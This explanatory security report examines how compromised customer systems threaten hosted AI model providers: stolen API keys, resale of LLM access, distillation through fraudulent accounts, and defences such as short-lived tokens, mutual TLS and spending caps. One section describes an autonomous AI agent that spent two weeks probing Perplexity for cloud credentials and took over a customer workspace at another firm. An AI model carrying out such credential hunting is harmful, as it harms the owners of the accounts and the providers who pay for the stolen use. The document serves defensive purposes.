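# Protecting AI model providers from attacks that start in a compromised customer system

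## What a compromised customer system can reach

A hosted AI model runs on computers that its users do not own. The provider is the organisation that runs the model and sells or grants access to it. Customers send the provider text over the internet and get text back. According to Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026), businesses have mostly had to use closed models this way because they cannot ordinarily run them themselves.

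A customer system is the computers, accounts and software that a customer uses to reach the model, including those of its contractors. It is compromised when someone other than its owner controls all or part of it. A provider with thousands of customers has to assume that some of their systems are compromised at any given time. How much harm an attacker can do to the provider depends on what the compromised system can reach, which varies a good deal with how the provider supplies the model.

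### One request, from end to end

A model consists largely of its weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the provider. The weights stay on an inference server, the machine that computes the answers, while customers use the model. A customer's software connects only to the API, an interface in front of that server.

Very little data passes between a customer's system and the model provider. A request to Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, carries a credential, a version number, the customer's text and sometimes the ID of a workspace (a subdivision of the customer's account), according to Anthropic's *API overview*. The sample response in Anthropic's *Messages examples* contains a one-word greeting, the model's name, the reason it stopped writing, and the number of tokens (word fragments) it read and wrote, which were 12 and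 6. The interface keeps no memory between requests, so the customer's software sends the whole conversation each time, and it can include earlier turns under the model's name that the model didn't write.

The provider identifies the caller by the credential that the customer's software attaches to every request, usually a secret string called an API key. Anthropic's *Authentication* also describes short-lived tokens, which software obtains by presenting proof of identity from a system the customer already trusts, such as its cloud account. Each of Anthropic's newer keys belongs to a named user or a service account, and every request acts as that identity. Its older workspace keys are not tied to a user or service account. All of these are bearer credentials, which means the server checks the string but cannot check who sent it.

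An API key lets its holder send requests to a model and read the answers, within limits on speed and spending. The key alone does not give access to the model's weights, because no API command returns them. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes an October 2023 statement in which OpenAI gave this as a reason for supplying its most capable models by API. The standard catalogue of ways to steal weights is *Securing Artificial Intelligence Model Weights*, a report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues from the research organisation RAND. It lists 38 distinct attack vectors, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from a co-author's company. But someone who holds only a key still needs something else, such as a flaw in the provider's servers, to reach the weights.

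### Five ways to supply a model

The provider's own API is the simplest arrangement. The provider operates everything from the network gateway to the inference server, and the customer's system connects only to the gateway. But customers can send more than text. Anthropic also runs customers' agents (programs in which the model carries out a series of actions) in isolated sandboxes that it manages, so some customer-directed code runs on the provider's side.

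A cloud platform that serves another company's model adds a third party, and it is hard to tell from the product names which company does what. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to Claude in two forms. On Amazon Bedrock, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, AWS operates the servers, checks identities, handles billing, sets the usage limits and processes the data. On the product called Claude Platform on AWS, AWS handles identity and billing, while Anthropic runs the model, sets the limits and processes the data. Google Cloud also offers one version that Google manages and one that Anthropic manages.

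The difference determines who can see an attack. On Bedrock, the model's maker hands over its software, and AWS copies it into an account that only the Bedrock team can enter. AWS's *Data protection* says that model makers therefore see neither the logs nor the customers' prompts. If someone hijacks a Bedrock customer and turns its access against Claude, AWS has the evidence but Anthropic does not. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says that, to detect abuse, the company retains all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, and for most OpenAI models the traffic that an automatic classifier has flagged, with exemptions for some customers. It does not share the retained text with the makers. Makers can set conditions, however, and AWS's *Data retention* says that some require human review by AWS before they will allow access to their models.

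A partner in a restricted preview still connects through an API, either the provider's or a cloud platform's, but its credential gives access to a model that the public cannot buy. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a model for cybersecurity and biology that only vetted organisations may use. It is the same underlying model as the public Claude Fable 5.2, whose safeguards block or limit work in risky areas. OpenAI (2026) similarly offers its GPT-6 Cyber model on Bedrock only to eligible AWS customers. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that, in an Anthropic test, an earlier Mythos model took 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows. A vetted partner's key is therefore worth much more to an attacker than an ordinary customer's key.

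Some platforms let customers upload their own programs or model weights, which the operator runs on servers that several customers share, each in a separate space, or tenant. AWS, for example, stores models that customers have customised on Bedrock and can encrypt them under the customer's own key. Under Microsoft's division of responsibilities, the cloud company secures the infrastructure, and a customer that brings its own model secures the model, data and applications. Customers have much closer contact with the operator's systems here than through an API, because their uploads execute on the operator's hardware, and an attacker who controls a customer's system can choose what to upload.

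The newest arrangement puts a closed model on the customer's premises. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership* (2026) announced on 2 December 2026 that Claude could run inside customers' data centres for the first time. The customer provides space and power, and AWS installs and operates the machines. *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that early adopters include Akbank, a Turkish bank that has to follow local data rules. According to Business Quarter, OpenAI's models are coming to the same product, and its management functions stay connected to a parent region of the AWS cloud. The customer's software still goes through the Bedrock API, so a compromised office laptop at the bank gets no closer to the weights than it would over the internet. However, the bank, not AWS, controls who can enter the building where the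 machines are kept.

NVIDIA, the chipmaker, has published a design that also lets the customer control the environment. The weights arrive encrypted, and a separate service releases the key only after the hardware supplies signed evidence about the code it is running, a check called attestation. NVIDIA says this protects both the model's maker and the customer's data, but it also sells the hardware, so the claim needs testing against an attacker who owns the machine.

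### Four things an attacker can attempt

From these five arrangements follow four routes of attack. They differ most in what the attacker has to control beforehand.

| What the attacker attempts | Asset at risk | What the attacker must already control | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the customer's access | Paid computing capacity; with a restricted model, its dangerous abilities | A working credential, or a machine or program that can obtain one | The customer, through its bill; the victims of whatever the attacker does with the model |
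| Learn about the model from its answers | The model's abilities and some facts about its construction | One or more accounts that can send many requests | The model's maker; also the customer, if the account is a hijacked one |
| Break out of the tenant | Other customers' data, the operator's servers, and any weights within reach of them | The ability to run code or load a model on shared servers, plus a flaw in the separation | Other tenants and the operator; the model's maker, if weights leave |
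| Read weights stored locally | The weights | The machine that holds them, through administrator rights or physical access, plus a way past its protections | The model's maker, for good: nobody can recall a copied file |

The first route is by far the easiest, since a single leaked string is enough. Learning from the model's answers falls in between, because it takes a large volume of answers but no break-in. The last two routes can do the provider the most harm and require the most from the attacker.

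The last column partly reflects contracts. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the customer is responsible for all activity under its account, must promptly report a compromise, and owes the account's fees, which initially include those an attacker runs up. But the terms exclude lost profits and cap each side's liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months, apart from certain claims by third parties. If an attacker used a small firm's account to collect training data for a rival model, then on a plain reading Anthropic could recover at most a year of the firm's fees and would bear the rest of the damage itself.

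Cloud companies call the division of security work between themselves and their customers shared responsibility. Microsoft splits an AI service into three layers: the platform that runs the model, the application built on it, and the way people use it. Microsoft says that customers must secure more as they build more of the service, and that even customers who use a finished product remain responsible for their own users' identities and access. AWS takes responsibility for Bedrock's infrastructure and tells customers to protect their account credentials. When a customer uses a model through another company's cloud, responsibility is divided among three parties. Anthropic's (2024) terms for Claude on Google's platform required the customer to secure its Google account and report intruders, named Google as host and manager, and disclaimed Anthropic's responsibility for the platform.

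| Party | What it looks after |
|---|---|
| Customer | Its machines, its staff's access, its credentials, and prompt notice of a compromise |
| Whoever operates the servers (the model's maker or a cloud platform) | Identity checks at the gateway, separation of tenants, logs, abuse detection, suspension |
| Model's maker, when a cloud platform operates the servers | The model itself, the conditions on which it lets the platform serve it, and the rules for its use |

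These lists define who is responsible for what, but they do not help much during an attack. A compromised customer's share of the work has by definition failed, and the provider is exposed to that failure however the contract divides responsibility.

### Why a perimeter does not keep this attacker out

Companies have traditionally protected servers with a perimeter. Firewalls and logins keep strangers out, and the systems inside place some trust in any traffic that gets through. This does little to stop an attacker who has compromised a customer's system, because the attacker uses the access that the provider built for customers and a credential that the provider issued. The gateway will accept that credential every time, as it is designed to.

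The provider does not administer the compromised server, so it cannot disconnect it, read its logs or wipe it, as it could with one of its own laptops. It can see only the content, timing and volume of the requests, and the network address they came from. When the customer uses a model through Amazon Bedrock, the model's developer does not have even that information.

Better credentials reduce the risk but don't eliminate it. Anthropic lets customers restrict a key to listed network addresses, which stops a thief from using a copied key on a machine elsewhere. It doesn't stop an intruder who sends requests from the customer's own server, because that address is allowed. Short-lived tokens also help only partly. Anthropic warns that a long-lived secret one step earlier in the chain can undermine them, and an attacker who controls the machine that fetches the tokens can keep fetching new ones.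 The provider therefore has to plan for hostile users who log in successfully, by restricting what each identity can do and monitoring what it does after login.

### Three kinds of hostile account

Three quite different situations produce a hostile account, though providers tend to group them all under "abuse". A response that suits one can be useless or harmful in another.

**A hijacked honest customer** is a real business whose access someone else is using. The intruder's purpose is often LLMjacking, which means using a victim's access to a hosted model without permission. The business has a payment history and a record of normal use, so the intruder's requests may stand out. It can also help the provider by confirming which requests are its own, replacing the key and cleaning the machine. Cutting off its access may stop its own products from working. Under its terms, Anthropic may suspend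 access if it reasonably believes the services are under attack or at risk. It accepts no liability for the consequences, but promises reasonable efforts to restore access once the cause is gone.

**A customer who is the attacker** has signed up under a real name and pays its bills. No credential has been stolen, so replacing the key doesn't help, and warning the account's owner only alerts the attacker. The provider has to rely on its contract instead. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to train competing models, to reverse engineer the service or to resell it without approval, and they require customers to answer reasonable questions about who they are and what they are doing. A rogue employee at an honest firm falls between this case and a hijacking, because the employee is using their own credential but the firm will probably help once it knows.

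**A fraudulent account** has no genuine customer behind it. The best public evidence comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which many legitimate customers would exceed. The spread was uneven, though, and Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges came through hundreds of accounts, an average of at least several thousand each. Anthropic made the attribution itself, using network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, corroboration by industry partners.

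The operator of such an account loses almost nothing when it is closed. In one case, an unofficial reseller sold access through accounts that were not its buyers' own. It ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with unrelated customers' traffic. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it. The accounts were spread across Anthropic's API and other companies' cloud platforms, so no single company could see the whole network. For that reason, Anthropic now shares technical indicators with cloud providers and rival laboratories.

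## How access to hosted models is stolen, tested and resold

Criminals have turned LLMjacking, the unauthorised use of a customer's model access, into a trade. The name comes from "cryptojacking", in which intruders mine cryptocurrency on a victim's computers. Sysdig, a cloud security company, says in a 2024 article reproduced by the AI Incident Database that its researchers coined the word. In *LLMjacking*, also written for Sysdig, Morin (2026) dates the practice to May 2024.

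Wiz's *LLMjacking via Laravel exploitation* describes an early case that had most of the parts of today's trade in stolen model access. The attackers broke into a public web application through a flaw in Laravel, a toolkit for building websites, copied the cloud credentials stored there and tried to reach Anthropic's Claude models with them. To manage several stolen accounts at once, they ran a reverse proxy, a program that takes in requests and passes them on. Such a proxy is all the machinery a reseller needs, because anyone using it can get answers from the model without seeing the credentials.

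By early 2026, separate groups were finding, testing and reselling access to AI models. Pillar Security's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* describes a campaign in which one set of machines scanned the internet for exposed AI systems, a second tested what the scanners found, and a marketplace called silver.inc sold discounted access to more than 30 model providers. The marketplace advertised on Discord and Telegram and accepted PayPal and cryptocurrency. Pillar's honeypots (decoy servers set up to attract attacks) recorded 35,000 attack sessions, about 972 a day. Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* places the campaign between December 2025 and January 2026. Because these sessions were attacks on decoys, they don't show how many real customers lost anything. Many of the targets were AI servers that organisations had left open on the internet, rather than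 accounts with a model provider.

Most public evidence on LLMjacking comes from companies that sell protection against it, so the published cases are probably worse than typical ones.

### Where credentials leak

*LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Google's investigators have seen thieves use model API keys, cloud service account keys, access tokens for the code-hosting site GitHub, and the tokens that keep a user logged in. A cloud identity can be more valuable than a model API key, because the thief may be able to raise its privileges and find further credentials. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) describes several incidents in which intruders switched on model services that the victim had never activated. A company can therefore be LLMjacked without having bought any AI, and it is unlikely to be monitoring a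 service it doesn't use.

Public code repositories are one common source of stolen keys. Developers write a key into a program for convenience and then publish the program. Deleting the key from the code afterwards doesn't help much, since the repository keeps its old versions and the key works until someone revokes it.

Attackers also steal access from developers' own computers. Unit 42, the threat research and incident response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, says attackers collect corporate developer accounts through phishing and through infostealers, malicious programs that copy saved passwords and tokens from an infected machine. Brokers then sell the accounts. A privileged developer account lets its holder create new keys, remove billing limits and turn off usage alerts and logging. Replacing only the key used in a suspicious request therefore leaves the intruder with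 the account and any other keys they have created.

Malicious software packages spread the theft from one developer to many. Programmers build on free packages that strangers publish, and npm is the main collection for JavaScript. In the attacks that Unit 42 describes, a malicious npm package steals credentials from the machine that installs it, then infects the packages that developer releases. Unit 42 thinks the credentials from two such campaigns, Shai-Hulud and Miasma, could supply resellers for years. That prediction depends on how many victims replaced their keys.

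A gateway, such as the open-source LiteLLM, is a program that sits between a company's applications and its model providers and stores many keys in one place. Brandefense's *AI Gateway Exploitation* argues that attackers value gateways more for the information they hold than for what they can run, and that companies have often put them on the public internet without network controls. Unit 42, whose parent company sells a gateway, recommends using one as a defence because it takes keys off developers' machines and shows who is using which model. Installing a gateway leaves fewer places where a key can leak, but a break-in at the gateway can expose all the company's keys at once.

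### The theft of METR's key

The most detailed public account of a single theft comes from the victim, METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, sometimes before their release. In March 2026, one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal server rented from Amazon. The researcher had deliberately made the server reachable from the internet, behind a Google login. The server held an API key for METR's general account, which covered only publicly available models.

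An AI tool had written most of the application from loose instructions. The login check was "fail-open", meaning that it let everyone in when it failed, and it failed without any warning. The application was open to the internet for several days while its owner believed it was protected.

METR suspects that the attacker found the agent by searching public records of newly registered websites for names that suggested AI agents. The attacker then got the agent's API key by asking the agent for it, without having to search the server's files. The attacker also installed their own login key so they could return, and used the stolen API key for three weeks. The usage was worth about $600,000, or nearly $29,000 a day.

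METR gives three reasons for not noticing. Its staff were used to experiments that consume huge amounts of model output and to odd errors when testing unreleased models, so messages about exceeded limits seemed normal. Not every user of its internal usage dashboard could see the requests that the provider had rejected for exceeding a limit. Finally, the model's developer had given METR the credits for free, so there was no bill to receive or budget to run out, and at the time there was no way to set a spending limit on such a key.

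The last reason matters most for a provider. Customers usually discover LLMjacking from their bill, but a research partner with free credits doesn't get one. Such a partner's normal use is also large and erratic, which makes a thief's traffic harder to spot. METR eventually realised that the growth was not part of an evaluation, traced it to the server and told the AI company. The company had been serving the requests for all three weeks, and nothing in METR's account suggests that it had alerted METR before then.

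METR then revoked the researcher's access, copied the server for investigation, replaced every credential on it and wiped the researcher's laptop. Calif, an outside security firm, confirmed that nothing beyond the one key had leaked. METR has since tightened its rules on putting its credentials on outside machines, introduced a security review for applications that researchers put online, and added spending alerts to keys where it can. The damage stayed small partly because METR keeps its access to unreleased models under separate credentials, which this researcher did not have. Two months later, other attackers probed METR's public systems, possibly looking for access to those models.

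### Testing a stolen credential

A thief who has just copied a key doesn't know whether it still works, which models it gives access to or what its spending limit is, so the thief first quickly tests it.

hrbrmstr (2026), in *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, measured how fast. The author, a security researcher who writes under that name, runs a small fleet of honeypots with a colleague, Glenn Thorpe. They planted files that appeared to hold AWS credentials. Each credential was a canary: it gave access to nothing, and any attempt to use it set off an alarm. Over six days from 29 August 2026, six machines rented from Google Cloud took 53 of these credentials by the article's summary, or 52 by its main text.

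The thief's program requested dozens of files by name from each decoy, including those where popular AI coding tools and the OpenAI and Anthropic software store their keys. It falsely identified itself as the web crawlers of AI companies, including xAI's GrokBot, apparently because many sites let those crawlers through. A site can detect this by checking the visitor's network address against the ranges those companies publish.

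On 29 August a machine in Tokyo took 17 sets of credentials from one decoy. Within ten seconds it used them to make 19 calls to Amazon Bedrock, all to Nova Micro, a small and very cheap model. On 3 September a machine in Brussels took a credential and made one such call, again after ten seconds. AWS refused every call because the canary credentials had a rule that denied all actions. The article's summary implies that the thief tried every stolen credential within ten seconds, but the text gives timings only for these two days.

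The choice of Nova Micro is a clue to motive, since people are unlikely to steal a credential just to use that model. hrbrmstr suggests it was used to check the key before listing it for sale, to run a large volume of simple work cheaply, or to find out what else the credential permits. hrbrmstr can't tell from the data which explanation is right, or whether the six machines belonged to one person or to several people with the same tools.

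Wiz has seen other attackers use scripts that work out a credential's permissions across several AI services without sending a real question to any of them, probably to avoid attention. Pillar Security found that testers in the Bizarre Bazaar campaign also rated the quality of the models' answers. A provider that looks only for heavy use will miss this testing.

Unit 42 has handled cases in which a reseller was using an accidentally exposed credential within minutes. Even if a customer replaces all its keys every night, a reseller can therefore have most of a day to use an exposed one.

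### An agent that searched for weeks

Attackers can catch careless customers by scanning for known file names, but a recent attack on Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, shows what they now try against more careful ones. In *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies*, Markovic (2026), citing Perplexity's write-up, reports that an autonomous AI agent spent two weeks looking for credentials that would give it access to Amazon Bedrock.

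The attacker made a few throwaway accounts in late October and explored slowly. On 2 November the agent sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes, roughly 60 a second, and two smaller bursts followed the next day. Many of the requests tried to trick Perplexity's servers into fetching an internal address from which cloud machines collect their credentials. The agent also guessed the names of secret files in Perplexity's cloud storage. AWS's audit logs recorded 3,681 failed lookups over 14 hours. To get around blocks, the attacker used more than 40 email accounts and about 290 network addresses.

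Perplexity says that none of the attacker's attempts worked. The company has an interest in saying so, but it could also read the attacker's notes, because during the attack its staff found a server with more than 10,000 files that the attacker had left open to the internet. The operation ran on Cairn, an open-source framework for automated security testing. A person sets the goal, and the software records what the agents learn and assigns the next tasks. In one campaign a single agent created 276 follow-up tasks over 19.5 hours. The agents marked 37 lines of attack as dead ends, then returned to 19 of them and used the failures as starting points for new attempts.

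The same files showed that the agent had got much further at two other companies, which Perplexity warned but did not name. At one, it found a customer's access token in the deleted history of a code repository. The token still worked, and the agent used it to take administrator control of that customer's workspace. A human attacker might not have bothered to read through old versions of the code, but doing so takes an agent very little effort. Providers should expect attackers to find customers' forgotten credentials more often than they used to.

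### Private use and resale

Some thieves use the access themselves, and others sell it. The best figures on real victims come from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), written with Mandiant, Google's incident response business. It draws on break-ins at financial, retail, technology and transport companies in the Americas and the Asia-Pacific region. The break-ins involved several cloud and model providers.

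According to the passages Muncaster quotes, fraudulent charges in some of these cases passed $100,000 in a day, and at some organisations the total reached $1 million before anyone revoked the access. In one case that Sugue describes, the intruder made more than 500,000 calls to a model in under eight hours, or over 17 a second. Because many accounts have no spending limit, a stolen model key can cost a victim more in an afternoon than cryptojacking, which usually causes losses slowly.

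The report calls the resellers' gateways "LLM Mixers", because each one pools many stolen keys behind one address and spreads buyers' requests among them. One such service offered unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month and ran up almost $1 million in charges to a single victim. It would take about 16,000 monthly subscriptions to cover that. Another attacker tracked the operation's cost on the victim's billing page and created short-lived service accounts in the victim's cloud, used them and then deleted them, which the report calls "burn and rotate". Revoking the account in the latest log entry doesn't stop this kind of attack, because the attacker has already deleted that account.

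Unit 42 reports that Chinese-language marketplaces such as Taobao carry advertisements for services known in the trade as transfer stations, which sell access to several companies' models at a fraction of the official price. The buyers are often ordinary developers who want cheap access. Many transfer stations run on free software called one-api or new-api, which rotates the real credentials, manages the buyers' accounts and routes each request. In some cases, Unit 42 traced large numbers of malicious requests to servers running new-api. Charges in cases like these reached nearly a million dollars before the victims found and stopped them.

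### What the studies of resellers found

Some of the access that resellers sell is not stolen, and they sometimes supply a different model from the one they advertise. Three academic studies from 2026 examined this market using different methods.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, looked for unofficial services in other researchers' code. They began with 2,113 papers with published code from two 2024 conferences. Of these, 92 used a language model through an API, including 21 that used what the study calls a shadow API, a service that sells access on its own credentials without disclosing where the answers come from. Searching for the same addresses elsewhere brought the total to 17 services and 187 papers. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17, and four have since closed. Eleven used one-api or related software, which Unit 42 also found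 in use with stolen keys. This may indicate stolen access, but the software is free and has legitimate uses.

The researchers then bought access to three of the services and compared their answers with those from the official APIs. On medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through the official API and about 37% through the shadow APIs. The researchers also used fingerprinting, which identifies a model from its characteristic replies to chosen questions. Of 24 endpoints (service and model pairs), 11 failed this check. The method was right 96% of the time in their own controlled trial. Some of the failures look like fraud, such as two services that sold GPT-5 but gave answers resembling those of a small open model. Others don't look like fraud, such as a service that seemed to answer requests for GPT-5 mini with the larger GPT-5.

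The evidence for newer models is similar but weaker. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. Ten charged less than the official price and ten charged the same or more. Answers differed noticeably from the official ones at seven of the cheaper relays and two of the others, though this gap could be due to chance (p = 0.07). When the researchers retested 35 pairs of relay and model 11 to 18 days later, seven had switched between passing and failing, so a buyer can't conclude much from a single good test. Five relays also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for identical requests, and the researchers could confirm that one of them charged for the extra tokens.

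Neither study shows where the relays get their access. Wu and colleagues also excluded services that take only cryptocurrency or have no English interface. Those services seem the most likely to use stolen keys, so stolen keys are probably less common in their sample than in the market as a whole.

Free access also supplies this market. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers 513 open-source projects that repackage the free use offered by a chatbot or coding tool as an API. The researchers traced 1,588 routes from these projects to 64 services. On about a fifth of the routes, the software could choose or rotate among several accounts, keeping each within its free allowance while total use far exceeded what one account allowed. Most of the projects (93%) date from 2026. Of the 62 services whose terms the researchers could read, 58 explicitly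 forbade at least one of these practices.

Promotional credits are a richer source. Google offers start-ups up to $350,000 in credits and Anthropic up to $100,000, according to *Inside the underground market for AI access* by Okta, which sells identity software. Okta found operators who register fake accounts in bulk, pool the credits and route paying customers' requests through the accounts. One reseller, Poison Claude, accidentally exposed part of its own system, revealing that it had nearly 900 active users.

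### What it costs the provider

In practice, a good part of the cost of LLMjacking falls on the provider, depending on where the reseller got its access, even though contracts mostly treat it as the customer's problem. If the victim pays the bill, the provider has sold computing at the normal price.

| Source of the access | Who pays for the computing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A paying customer's stolen credential | The customer, unless the provider waives the charge or the customer cannot pay | The cases of Google Threat Intelligence Group and Unit 42 |
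| A stolen credential with free research credits | The provider that gave the credits | METR |
| Promotional credits gathered through fake accounts | The company that gave the credits | The resellers that Okta found |
| Free use of a chatbot or coding tool | The company that offers it | The projects that Hou and colleagues collected |

Even in the first row, the provider may be unable to collect the bill. Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026) describes a small Mexican company that usually spent about $180 a month on Google's AI services. In February 2026 someone used its key to run up $82,314 in about two days. Google had not reduced the bill when the story appeared in March. Unit 42 says victims have very little recourse and that such a charge can bankrupt a small firm. A provider that insists on payment may get nothing and lose the customer,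 but always forgiving these bills gives customers less reason to protect their keys.

Stolen use also takes up a provider's limited computing capacity, since requests from a mixer occupy chips just as legitimate requests do. None of the published cases includes a figure for this loss.

The provider logs requests from a mixer's buyers under the victim's name, alongside the victim's own requests. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told Sugue that criminals steal access partly to run automated attacks on other targets. If the provider trusts the account because of its clean history, the misuse continues, but banning the account shuts out an innocent business while the mixer moves its buyers to another key.

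Resale also gets around a provider's decisions about whom to serve. Zhang and colleagues note that OpenAI does not offer direct API access in China, Russia or Iran, and that Anthropic bars sales in regions it does not support. They found that most researchers whose papers used shadow APIs worked in places with such restrictions, especially China. Most of them were probably just trying to do their research. But a reseller's gateway hides a sanctioned organisation just as well, and it can also supply a rival laboratory with answers for distillation.

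Buyers also take a risk, because a relay's operator can read everything they send through it. Unit 42 warns that operators may search that traffic for sensitive data and later use it against the buyers. For example, if a developer pastes a configuration file containing an API key into a cheap coding assistant that runs through a relay, the operator may resell that key.

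## Issuing credentials that are worth little when stolen

A stolen API key is worth money because it usually works from any computer and keeps working until someone revokes it. Providers can make stolen credentials worth less by issuing ones that expire within an hour or that work only with a private key the thief doesn't have.

These measures stop attackers from using copied credentials but do much less against an intruder who sends requests from the customer's own machine. To contain that intruder, the provider has to limit the credential's permissions and spending.

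### What a copy is worth

| Credential | What a thief can do with a copy | What an intruder on the customer's machine can do |
|---|---|---|
| Long-lived API key | Use it from anywhere until someone revokes it | The same, and copy the replacement too |
| Key limited to one project or model | Use it from anywhere, but only for that project or model | The same, within the same limits |
| Short-lived token | Use it from anywhere until it expires, often within an hour | Keep fetching new tokens |
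| Key or token that also requires a private key | Nothing, unless the thief copied the private key as well | Send requests through the machine, and copy the private key if it is an ordinary file |

Customers usually decide how long a key lasts. Anthropic offers lifetimes from three hours to 30 days, a custom period, or "Never", and a customer's administrators can set a maximum that rules out "Never". On Amazon Bedrock, a short-term key lasts at most 12 hours and a long-term key lasts until a date the customer chooses. A customer can also create a long-term key that never expires, according to AWS News' *Securing Amazon Bedrock API keys* (2025). Administrators can forbid such keys with rules that AWS (2025) introduced to control the type and lifetime of Bedrock keys. AWS's *API keys* recommends long-term keys only for trying out the service.

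A key's scope matters too, as Google's recent trouble shows. For years Google used one key format both for public identification, such as showing a map on a web page, and for access to sensitive services. It told developers they could safely put these keys in public code. Truffle Security's *Google API keys weren't secrets. But then Gemini changed the rules* reports that such keys could also open Gemini, Google's AI model, and that the researchers used old public keys to reach Google's own internal Gemini. On 19 June 2026 Google stopped accepting unrestricted keys for Gemini. New keys from its developer site, called authorization keys, each act as a named service account and by default work only with the Gemini API. Google scheduled all older keys to stop working in September 2026.

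### How a program gets a token without storing a key

Workload identity federation lets a program prove its identity with something its own platform already gives it, so the customer has no API key to store. Before the first request, an administrator tells the provider which outside identity system to trust, creates a service account, and writes a rule that connects the two. The exchange then goes as follows in Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation*:

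1. The customer's platform, for example AWS or GitHub, gives the program an identity token. This is a short signed statement of who issued it, which program it describes and when it expires.
2. The program sends the identity token to Anthropic and names the rule it wants to use.
3. Anthropic checks the signature against the platform's public keys and compares the statement with the rule. By default it refuses an identity token with a serial number that it has already exchanged.
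4. Anthropic returns an access token that acts as the service account. It lasts an hour by default, and the rule can set anything from one minute to a day.
5. The program attaches the access token to its requests, as it would a key. Anthropic's software library starts a new exchange two minutes before the token expires.

The access token also can't last longer than twice the time left on the identity token, apart from a one-minute minimum. If the identity token has ten minutes left, the access token lasts at most twenty. OpenAI's *Workload identity token exchange* sets a stricter limit: an access token lasts at most an hour and expires no later than the identity token.

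An overly broad rule can undo much of this. OpenAI's *Workload identity federation* gives an example in which a job on GitHub must come from a particular code repository and from that repository's main branch to get access. Without the branch condition, anyone who could run a job on an experimental branch could get a token.

Federation also does not reduce what a credential can do by default. Anthropic's standard setting gives the token the same access as an ordinary workspace key, and OpenAI leaves the service account's permissions as they are unless the customer narrows them. A stolen token therefore often gives a thief the same access as a stolen key, though for less time.

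An intruder on the machine can read the identity token from the same place the program does and exchange it. Anthropic's single-use check stops the intruder from reusing a token that the program has already exchanged, but not from requesting a new one. Sometimes the attacker doesn't need to be on the machine, because cloud platforms often hand out identity tokens at an internal address like the one that the agent attacking Perplexity tried to reach.

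### Requiring a private key as well

When a browser connects to a website over TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, the website proves its identity with a certificate. In mutual TLS, the customer's program must also present a certificate and prove that it holds the matching private key, without sending the key. In a related method, DPoP (short for "demonstrating proof of possession"), the program signs each request, and the server accepts an access token only with a signature from the private key tied to that token.

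OpenAI lets any API customer turn on mutual TLS. According to OpenAI's *Mutual TLS*, the customer uploads and activates a root certificate, and every request in that project or organisation then needs both an accepted certificate and the usual key or token. Someone who finds only the API key on GitHub can't use it. xAI offers a similar feature to enterprise customers on request, according to its *mTLS Authentication*.

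OpenAI's version, however, checks the token and the certificate separately. It does not tie a token to one certificate or use DPoP, so an attacker who has stolen one accepted certificate can use it with a token taken from a different machine in the same project.

A stolen certificate is also awkward to cancel. OpenAI doesn't check issuers' lists of cancelled certificates, so the customer has to write a filter that excludes the stolen one or deactivate the root certificate. Deactivating the root cuts off every machine that relies on it, unless the customer has a replacement ready. Customers can avoid some of this by keeping the private key in a security chip that won't release it. An intruder then has to send requests through the customer's machine, and loses access when the customer cleans that machine.

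### Limits that apply to an intruder too

A list of allowed network addresses forces an intruder who resells access to send all the buyers' traffic through an allowed machine, where the customer may notice it. The list doesn't stop an intruder on that machine from using the credential there. OpenAI applies a customer's address list to federated tokens as well as keys. Anthropic and Google also offer such lists, and customers have to set them up.

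Restrictions on which models a credential can use, and how fast, work wherever the request comes from. OpenAI's *Rate limits and spend with Terraform* describes limits on how many requests and tokens a project can use with each model. A customer whose support chatbot runs on a small, cheap model can set very low limits for expensive models, so that someone who takes over the chatbot can't do much with them.

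Giving each program its own key or service account also limits the damage, because the customer can see which credential the attacker used and revoke it without stopping the other programs. METR's separate credentials for unreleased models are an example.

Spending controls come in two forms that customers easily confuse. An alert sends a message but lets requests continue, while a hard cap makes requests fail once spending reaches the limit. OpenAI's *Spend limits* describes both. Its hard cap applies monthly to a project or the whole organisation, but only after the customer turns on enforcement. OpenAI warns that recorded spending can slightly exceed the cap.

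Accounts differ on whether OpenAI's project spending caps stop requests. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI*, welcomed a new project cap that would make the company reject further requests once it was reached. A later discussion on OpenAI's forum, *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, quotes a description of the monthly budget as an alert that doesn't block requests. In May 2026 a customer complained in *Per project and per organization spending limits buttons missing* that a project had spent $1,800 against a $1,000 cap. Another customer replied that hard caps had not worked for about a year, which the first disputed. These complaints are unverified, but a customer can test a cap by setting it to a few dollars and trying to exceed it.

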